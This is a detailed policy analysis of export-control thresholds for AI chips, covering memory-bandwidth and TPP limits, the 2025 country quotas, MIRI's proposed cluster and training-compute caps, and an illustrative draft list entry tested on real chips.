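In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It did this by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The numbers came out through Intel, another American chipmaker, which told Chinese customers, according to press reports, that a chip needed a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

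- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first figure. Because any one condition was enough, Nvidia couldn't repeat what it had done with the H800. Its next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used GDDR memory with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit and about 65% below the H20's. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fit the threshold, but this time it gave up most of the memory bandwidth that the government wanted to restrict.

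The government began to license the H20 again in August 2025, so the limits had little time to take effect. In any case, a binding list could not work through private letters, because licensing offices in other countries would need the figures and a state cannot breach a threshold it has not been told about. The American government has still kept the method. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a provision in a November 2026 rule that lets the bureau notify companies individually that specified items need a licence.

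### The January 2026 rule

The first published American limit on the memory bandwidth of a finished AI chip came in a rule that relaxed the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless there was a strong reason to grant it. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, includes both HBM and GDDR.

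The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,919, which is 0.4% below the TPP limit, so officials probably set that limit at a round number just above the chip's score. The chip's memory bandwidth is about 8% below the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of around 56,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

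These two limits are also joined by "and", but with the opposite effect from 2022. A chip must be below both limits to qualify for the easier review, so exceeding either one keeps it under the presumption of denial. A chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would not qualify. Drafters who copy wording from an American rule should therefore check whether meeting its conditions subjects a chip to control or releases it.

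The other conditions make it hard to design a special chip for the Chinese market. The product must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The total TPP of units shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total for the same product shipped to American customers, so a manufacturer that sells none of a product in the United States could not ship any of it to China by this route.

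The definitions are useful for an international list. Total DRAM bandwidth includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Interconnect bandwidth is the sum of both directions over all inputs and outputs, including the connection to the rest of the server but excluding links to other chips in the same package. If the chip reaches some of its memory over the interconnect, the exporter must count that bandwidth as either DRAM or interconnect bandwidth, but may choose which.

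That last choice leaves a gap, because the January rule has no interconnect limit. A designer could attach extra memory through the interconnect and report a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This is unlikely under the American rule, because the product must already be on sale. An international entry without that requirement would need a limit on the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth, like the 1,700 GB/s in Intel's account.

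Exporters must also have an independent laboratory check every shipment, although the laboratory may test a sample it selects from the batch. The laboratory confirms the TPP, the memory and interconnect bandwidths, and the amount of memory in the package. The bureau evidently expects laboratories to be able to measure data movement as well as arithmetic, which weakens the objection that these properties are too complicated for a legal test. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there, so other states would have to agree on laboratories they all trust.

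The next day, President Trump set a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the tariff identifies them by similar but not identical parameters, and that chips made abroad would presumably incur it when they enter the United States for testing. In the same week, then, one government used different numbers in two instruments to describe nearly the same products.

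*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites estimates that the rule would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s and that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' TPP. A million H200s equal about 6.7 million H20s by TPP but only 1.2 million by memory bandwidth, so the concession looks much smaller to someone mainly worried about text generation. It is uncertain how many chips China will admit. Covington reports that the Chinese government told companies in January that it would not approve H200 imports outside specific exceptions, such as for research institutions.

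Both limits appear to have stayed the same through December 2026. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed a date in a note about chip factories and packaging companies. The November rule made larger changes, including a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) list the rule's main provisions without mentioning a change to the 21,000 or 6,500 limits.

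The new data-centre threshold counts only TPP, so an H100 and an H200 use up the same share of the allowance, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also leaves out HBM sold separately. The United States left memory out of its criteria for renting out chips' computing power in the same year that it used memory as a criterion for selling chips.

### Whether a binding list should include these limits

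The case for a memory limit is strongest if the list is meant to deny AI to a particular state or armed group. Such a buyer may not plan to train a large model, since it can download a published one. It needs chips that can run the model, and when the model serves only a few users, the chips' speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. A list based only on TPP and performance density would let it buy H20s.

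For a list that aims to slow the training of the most advanced models, a TPP threshold is mostly sufficient, because a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But training a model and running it are less distinct than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating this text can take up much of the computing, so fast memory helps with this part of training too.

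A memory limit has the drawback of affecting chips that companies buy to run chatbots, translation services and search engines. An importing state could reasonably complain that a rule against dangerous AI development was keeping it from using AI at all. This matters less if the list requires a licence and officials grant most applications than if it bans the goods outright.

A memory limit alone would also cover some scientific computers. Weather models do few operations on each number they fetch, so their users pay for fast memory. The Japanese company NEC makes a processor for such work with a memory bandwidth of about 1,530 GB/s and a TPP of only about 200. It would exceed the 1,400 GB/s limit Intel described, although it is a poor choice for AI.

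Drafters could avoid this by combining the memory limit with a low minimum TPP, such as 500. The 2022 rule also joined two conditions with "and", but its 600 GB/s limit matched a leading product, so a modest cut was enough to escape it. To get below a TPP of 500, Nvidia would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the H20's remaining arithmetic performance. A chip at that minimum with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would reach its arithmetic limit at about eight simultaneous users and would make little commercial sense in a large data centre. It could still generate text quickly for one user, so this version would not stop a buyer who needed only that.

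The memory bandwidth limit could be higher than the April 2025 limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, so a limit of 2,000 GB/s would exclude it from this test and still cover the H20 by a wide margin. Memory bandwidth also grows more slowly than arithmetic performance, so the limit would need to be revised less often than a TPP threshold.

The evidence for an interconnect limit is weaker. Nvidia complied with the only published one with little loss to its customers, and software can compensate for slow links but not for a lack of arithmetic throughput. The links don't matter to a buyer who runs a model on a single chip. A slow interconnect would be more useful as a condition for exempting gaming cards, because it makes them harder to combine into a large training cluster. Manufacturers who wanted the exemption would have to leave out the fast links,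 and a data-centre chip without them would be less useful to anyone planning a large training run.

However the list uses interconnect, it should count links that are present on the silicon but switched off. A border test measures only the links enabled at the time, so it would not have shown that the H800 shared its silicon with the H100. The 2022 rule addressed this by including chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s. An international entry could keep that wording and require manufacturers to declare how they disabled the links and whether they can be re-enabled.

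## Thresholds for clusters and training runs

A limit on individual chips does not cap the total computing power a buyer can acquire. Drafters need a unit that adds chips together to do that. Governments and researchers have used three: the total TPP shipped to a country or buyer, the capacity of a connected cluster, and the FLOP used in a training run. Officials can calculate total shipments from sales records, but applying a cluster limit requires knowing where the chips are, and applying a training limit requires knowing how they are being used.

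### Quotas for countries and buyers

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set quotas on most countries' imports of AI chips. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would normally approve licence applications until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Close allies were exempt from the quotas. Applications for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial.

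Each of the other countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s. Because the unit was TPP, importers could mix products. The same allocation would have covered about 14,000 B300s.

The rule (BIS, 2025) also let any one buyer receive a smaller amount each year without a licence. Companies that met strict security requirements could become "national validated end users" and buy far more. A briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), puts their limit at about 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

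| Who | Period | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence | each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country | 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One validated company | two years | about 5,060 million | 320,000 |

The country's quota was much looser than its headline number because neither small orders nor validated companies' purchases counted against it. On paper, thirty buyers using the full small-order allowance could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year quota. Rhodium Group points out that chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count either.

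Even specialists can misread the period a quota covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives the quota as 50,000 GPUs a year, three times the actual amount. A binding text should state the period next to the number and specify whether a country can carry unused capacity forward.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the quotas counted only shipments from 1 January 2025 onward, so chips that a country already had did not use up its allocation. BIS planned to publish each country's running total on a public dashboard. But in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the framework. The quotas are a useful drafting model, but they provide no evidence about enforcement.

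The January 2026 rule's 50% limit on chip sales to China is also a quota, but a proportional one. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application, so the ceiling rises as American customers buy more. A proportional quota does not have to be reset when chips improve. But a binding list would need a different reference figure, because few states would accept a ceiling that depends on American purchases.

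### Limits on clusters

An import quota still allows the owner to put all the chips in one building, which is the best arrangement for a large training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 addressed this by requiring reports on clusters in one data centre with links above 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The order did not specify a bit length, so its threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

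The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has proposed a far lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Any cluster above the limit would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

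A cluster exceeds the limit if its chips total more than 253,184 TPP (16 × 15,824) or if they have more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together over any network. The number of chips needed to exceed the limit depends on the model:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips to exceed the TPP limit | Chips to exceed the memory limit |
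|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 10 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 14 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 | 5 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |

The memory test makes the largest difference for the H20, for which a limit on TPP alone would be very lenient. The table also shows a small drafting error. The TPP limit is meant to equal exactly sixteen H100s, but the H100's highest score is 15,832, at 8 bits, so sixteen of them exceed it by 0.05%. Drafters should avoid setting a threshold exactly at the level of a product that many people own.

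An earlier version of the draft defined a cluster by computing capacity alone, with no memory limit (*Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers). Scher and colleagues included a memory limit to prevent people from secretly training a model across several small clusters. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store each parameter along with its latest correction and running averages of past corrections, so 1,280 GB holds at most 80 billion parameters. With more memory, each site could keep a complete copy of a larger model and exchange results only occasionally. Within the limit, the group would have to split the larger model between sites, and the parts would need to communicate constantly over slow links.

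Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s, or about 3 GB/s, because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so home computers don't count as a cluster just because they are online. The "same place" condition needs more care because it might require a gaming café with 50 expensive computers to declare itself, even if nobody had connected their graphics cards for training. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI, and 48 RTX 4090s exceed the TPP limit. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex, which could exclude such cases.

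### Limits on training runs

The computing used to train a language model depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. The standard estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite.

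A developer whose model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must normally assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Caputo notes that the European Commission can also classify a model on other evidence, so a developer may have these duties even if its model falls below the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

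Executive Order 14110 set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards it. The 2025 framework applied the same threshold to exports of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. According to BIS, the control did not cover models whose weights were already public, or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. In practice, the threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

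These laws impose duties on developers or restrict exports, but none of them bans training above a certain size. The MIRI draft does:

| Instrument | Training FLOP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | above 10²² | approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, post-training | above 10²³ | ban |
| MIRI draft | above 10²⁴ | ban |
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ | duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | above 10²⁶ | reports to the government |
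| California law | above 10²⁶ | published safety information and incident reports |
| 2025 framework (rescinded) | 10²⁶ or more | export licence for closed weights |

Post-training is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at programming. The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them. Its lower limit on post-training is meant to stop large modifications.

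The general ban's threshold of 10²⁴ is below the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more capability from the same computing. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what states already have. The draft's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

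### Converting chips into training time

A cluster limit supports a training limit only if a cluster below the first would take impractically long to reach the second. The time is:

Time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved)

Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% of that peak, they do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. The table shows the same calculation for the small-order allowance and the country quota of 2025, assuming the buyer connects all the chips.

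| H100s | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,700 | 4 hours | 41 hours | 17 days | 6 months | 4.7 years |
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 84 minutes | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

The American quotas and the MIRI draft clearly had different purposes. In less than three weeks, a company using one year's small-order allowance could carry out a training run that the draft bans. A country that used its whole allocation in one data centre could pass the American 10²⁶ threshold in two months.

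Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak performance, which they consider realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips, but consider reaching the ban threshold somewhat impractical.

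One could object that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. By one estimate, the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 2,500 years at 40% of peak performance. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, matching those models would still take 250 years. Even then, it would take 64 H100s more than 60 years, and a limit of 64 would exempt many more university laboratories and small companies.

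That calculation compares the cluster with today's largest models, but the draft's limit has to protect a ban at 10²⁴. With 64 H100s, a developer could reach 10²⁴ in 15 months at 40% of peak, or in six months on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. With 16 H100s, it would take five years at 40% of peak, so 16 is a reasonable limit for anyone who accepts the ban at 10²⁴. If the ban were at 10²⁵, a limit of 160 H100s would give the same delay. The disagreement is about how much training is dangerous, which calculations about chips can't settle.

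Scher and colleagues also considered who would have to comply and whether inspectors could find them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some researchers would notice it. Authorities can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because lower limits would be even harder. But they say it might have to fall to eight.

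There is a better case that 16 is too high for the post-training ban. At 8 bits and 50% of peak, 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a small company could illegally modify a powerful downloaded model in that time without owning enough chips to have to declare them. Halving the cluster limit would only extend this to about five months. Because the cluster limit gives little protection, the authorities would need informants and checks on chip sales to enforce the ban.

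Newer chips weaken the limit further if training works at very low precision. TPP gives low-precision operations less weight, but the draft counts each one in full toward training FLOP. Four B300s stay under both the TPP and memory limits, and at 4 bits and 40% of peak they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 17 months, compared with five years for 16 H100s at 16 bits. A treaty that uses both TPP and training FLOP should weight low-precision operations the same way in both.

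### Objections to cluster and training limits

A developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Five clusters of 16 H100s would cost around $2.5 million at 2025 prices and would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year if they lost no time exchanging results. The exchanges may not be much of an obstacle. Sending an 80-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about 21 minutes, and some training methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

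Distributing a banned training run would not make it legal under the MIRI draft, because the ban applies to the whole run and chips that work together count as one cluster, however slow their connection. But the chips would be hard to find. Besides limiting memory, the draft would restrict research into distributed training and require governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and protect whistleblowers. These measures seem weak against a group that needs only 80 chips. They look much stronger against a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 40,000 H100s running for a year and cost $1.25 billion in chips alone. Distributed training is therefore a serious objection to a ban with a low compute threshold, but a weaker one to a limit on the largest models.

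Training FLOP also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when given more time to do so. Caputo argues that laws based on the size of the initial training run may miss these improvements. He doubts that the EU Act's phrase about cumulative training compute covers them without a strained reading.

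Scher and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments must control running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. They propose stopping before such a model exists. That was already difficult when they published the draft in November 2025, and it gets harder with every generation of models. Limits on chips are less vulnerable to this objection, because a quota restricts the computing available for both training and running models. The draft's monitored facilities could continue to run existing models, but inspectors would at least know where the chips were.

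Part of the problem is how training is defined. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but does not explicitly include generating the answers that the model learns from. A developer might therefore claim that this step is ordinary use. A binding text should explicitly count it as training.

The most basic objection is that FLOP is a poor measure of danger. A large model for driving cars may be harmless, while a small one trained on biological data may be dangerous, which is why the revoked American order had a separate threshold for biology. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. This is a good reason for using a threshold to trigger an inspection, but a weaker reason for a ban, because a mistake then stops useful work or lets a dangerous model through without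 review. The draft's exemptions help with harmless large models, but catching small dangerous ones would still require a lower threshold or a different test.

### Which units fit a list of goods

An aggregate quota fits an export list fairly well. Licensing officers multiply the number of chips by each chip's TPP and add the result to a running total. Under a binding list, however, several countries may supply the same buyer, so one body has to keep the total for all of them.

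In Resolution 2397 (2017), the Security Council capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year and required suppliers to report their deliveries every 30 days to the 1718 Committee, which oversees the sanctions. The committee's experts later reported evidence that undeclared transfers between ships had taken imports well over the cap. Chips are smaller and easier to hide than oil, but they have serial numbers, and few companies make the most advanced ones.

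A list of goods can only partly cover clusters. Some manufacturers sell a cluster as a single product, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 GPUs that exceeds the MIRI limit by itself. A list could also require a licence for any consignment above a certain total TPP. Under the 2025 framework, exporters who notified BIS of certain shipments had to state the total TPP of the cluster that the chips would join. But the buyer can move the chips afterwards. The MIRI draft therefore requires each country to register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips still count until somebody certifies their destruction. Checking compliance requires inspectors who can enter buildings, which a customs service has no power to do.

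Training FLOP is the least suitable unit for a list of goods, because the same chip can do both permitted and banned work. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would submit its code, data and estimated FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. An export list can use training FLOP only for model weights, and even then an officer could not check the number, because the file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on.

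The chip entry still affects how well a cluster limit works. If the list covered every chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, a buyer using only uncontrolled chips would need 159 of them to exceed the draft's TPP limit. If the threshold were 4,800, the buyer would need 53.

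## Drafting an entry and testing it on real chips

The entry below is an illustration that no government or international body has adopted. It is written for a worldwide licence rule and uses the American definition of total processing performance (TPP), so licensing offices could reuse figures that exporters already calculate.

> **Illustration: advanced AI chips**
>
> Nobody may export integrated circuits, or boards, computers or other equipment containing them, without a licence if any one of the circuits has:
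>
> (a) a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
>
> (b) a TPP of 500 or more and a memory bandwidth of 2,000 GB/s or more.
>
> *Exclusion.* Paragraph (a) does not cover a finished graphics card, or a computer containing a single such card, if the card has no more than 32 GB of memory and exchanges no more than 150 GB/s with other chips, not counting its own memory and display outputs.
>
> *Note 1.* TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, for dense matrices, at the bit length that gives the highest result. Chips soldered to the same board count as one. If the manufacturer publishes no rate, calculate it at the base clock speed. A higher measured rate replaces the calculated one.
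>
> *Note 2.* Include any performance that someone could switch on without replacing part of the chip.
>
> *Note 3.* The manufacturer must give licensing offices these figures, with evidence, on request. Until it does, the chip counts as listed if it has high-bandwidth memory or more than 30 billion transistors.
>
> *Unlisted chips.* An exporter also needs a licence for unlisted or excluded chips with a combined TPP of 250,000 or more if it knows, or its government has told it, that the buyer will connect them in one cluster.
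>
> *Review.* The parties review the figures every year. Existing figures apply until new ones replace them.

### Why the entry takes this form

The opening words cover boards and computers because an exporter could otherwise solder a listed chip to a board and declare only the board. The American list does this through a separate entry for computers, 4A090.a. *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), an article on the legal news site Mondaq, quotes that entry as covering computers and assemblies containing integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" for chips. A single entry for all three avoids arguments about which heading applies. Nvidia, for example, sells "superchips" that combine a general processor with one or two GPUs and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, can operate as complete systems.

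The words "any one of the circuits" keep ordinary equipment off the list. Without them, the dozens of weak processors in a cabinet of office servers could together reach 4,800.

Paragraph (b) replaces the American test for performance density with one for memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth, unlike die area, is on most data sheets, so more licensing offices could apply the test. However, it misses small data-centre chips with slow memory. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of roughly 294 square millimetres. Its density of 6.6 puts it in the upper American tier, but the illustrative entry does not cover it. This gap is probably acceptable in a worldwide rule, because a buyer would need about eight L4s to match the TPP of one H100.

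The review clause keeps the old figures in force if the parties cannot agree on new ones. If the entry expired instead, any state able to block a renewal could end the control by withholding its agreement.

### Results for eight chips

The figures in the table are taken from the manufacturers' published specifications or calculated by multiplying them. Huawei's are the least certain because they come from a September 2025 company presentation rather than a full data sheet. The last column shows a stricter version of the entry for an embargo on one state, which lowers the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and removes the exclusion for graphics cards.

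| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Worldwide licence | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 60,400 | 8,000 | listed | listed |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | listed | listed |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,400 | listed | listed |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3,200 | listed | listed |
| Nvidia H20 (export model) | 2,368 | 4,000 | listed, by memory | listed |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 1,792 | excluded | listed |
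| Nvidia RTX 5070 (gaming) | 1,976 | 672 | not listed | listed |
| Intel Core Ultra 7 258V (laptop) | 920 | 137 | not listed | not listed |

The data-centre chips are all far from the thresholds. The 910C would still be on the list even if Huawei's figure were too high by a factor of two. The H20 is listed only under paragraph (b), but it has twice the memory bandwidth that paragraph requires.

Two of the scores depend on details that an inexperienced office could miss. The MI355X performs 6-bit operations as fast as 4-bit ones, so it scores highest at 6 bits, a format that few buyers ask about. At 8 or 16 bits it would score about 40,300. Intel's laptop chip contains a general processor, a graphics processor and a small AI processor, which together perform 115 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An official who took only the AI processor's 47 trillion from an advertisement would calculate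 a TPP of 376 instead of 920.

Google mostly rents out its TPUs rather than selling them. It would still need a licence to ship them to its own data centres abroad, because a licence rule covers moving goods, not only selling them.

Ordinary server processors are harder to score than data-centre GPUs because they often have no advertised rate that fixes the figure, so the result depends on which clock speed is used. Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, each able to do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock tick. Its TPP is about 4,190 at its base speed of 2 billion ticks a second, and about 6,710 at the 3.2 billion it can reach with all cores active. Note 1 therefore specifies the base clock. It also counts chips together only if the manufacturer has soldered them to the board, because many servers hold two processors in removable sockets, and adding their scores would put a lot of normal office equipment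 under licence.

### Gaming cards and the seller's intent

The RTX 5090, like the RTX 4090, has a higher TPP than the H20, although the H20 is far better suited to data centres. American law keeps weaker gaming cards off the list by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

The classification of many products depends on those words. The RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a performance density of about 7.5, so it would be in the same tier as the H100 if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. For China, Nvidia sold the RTX 5090 D, a slower version of the RTX 5090 whose TPP of about 4,750 keeps it within the exemption.

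The test can give different results for the same silicon. Nvidia puts one chip design in both the RTX 5090 and a server card, the RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition, which has three times as much memory. The licence terms for Nvidia's gaming drivers forbid most data-centre use. These terms support Nvidia's account of its intentions, but they will not stop a buyer from using gaming cards in a data centre in a country where Nvidia cannot enforce them.

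A government can tolerate this if it regulates a handful of companies and can ask for their marketing plans. Under a binding list, each state would judge its own manufacturers' intentions, and a state that wanted its chipmakers to sell more could accept whatever they said their chips were for.

The illustration therefore relies on physical properties. Memory size separates the two Nvidia cards, because the RTX 5090 has 32 GB and the server card has 96 GB. The limit of 150 GB/s on data exchange with other chips comes from a lower-level American entry, 3A991.p, and rules out the fast links used in large clusters. The RTX 5090's connection to the rest of the computer runs at 128 GB/s, counting both directions. Its display outputs could add about 36 GB/s and put the card over the limit, so the text has to exclude them from the total.

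Physical tests can be evaded after export, because a workshop can replace a card's memory with larger chips. The exclusion covers only finished cards, because a factory could mount a loose graphics chip on a board with more memory. Many card factories are in China, so shipments of loose chips to them would need licences. Officials could issue one licence for a year's supply to a known factory, but they would still have to check that the factory made the chips into cards.

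### Chips without published figures

If a chip has no data sheet, its designer still knows how fast it is but may have reasons to conceal that or lie about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in January 2025 that companies trying to evade its controls could misstate a chip's performance to the foundry. Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design file. The bureau also concluded that chips could reach the controlled range with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level it had earlier used as a warning sign.

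To fix this, the bureau shifted the burden of proof to exporters. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, the rule presumes that the chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090. The exporter can overcome the presumption if the chip comes from a designer the bureau trusts. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished product has fewer transistors than a set limit. For products without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

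The bureau preferred these measures because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packaging company knows how many dies it put in the package. But transistor counts are a poor guide to AI performance. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. The M3 Max avoids the presumption because Apple is one of the 33 designers on the bureau's first approved list.

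That list would be hard to reproduce internationally. Companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo cannot apply. The rule of November 2026 also affects friendlier states. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the intermediate "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them. China, which has a veto, would hardly accept a Council list that presumed its companies to be dishonest. Note 3 applies the same presumption to every designer and lets any of them overcome it with evidence. American encryption controls already impose a similar duty, requiring product details to be available on request so that officials can establish whether the product meets the criteria.

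A laboratory can also measure the chip's performance, so the chip can be listed without a data sheet. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. If the chip does this at 16 bits in two milliseconds, it performs 550 trillion operations a second and has a TPP of at least 8,800.

Showing that a chip falls below the threshold is harder, because a test program rarely reaches the chip's theoretical peak. A measured rate of 250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,000, but if the program reached only 75% of the peak, the chip's true TPP is about 5,330. A sensible rule would treat any chip that measures above, say, 70% of the threshold as listed until the manufacturer proves that its true TPP is below the threshold.

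The laboratory should time the test with its own equipment. The H100 has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari warns that firmware can access them and that they were designed for debugging. The laboratory can also check its results against the chip's power consumption. The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires applicants to state a chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP, so a sample that draws far less during the test is probably running below full speed.

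None of this settles who makes the final decision on a chip's classification. The exporting state's licensing office would have to classify the chip first, since it handles the application. If another state disagreed, a laboratory that both states accept could test a sample bought on the open market, and the result could go into a shared register of part numbers for customs officers.

### Chips slowed by firmware

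A manufacturer can use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to hold a fast chip below a threshold, but such limits do not always last. In 2021 Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter.

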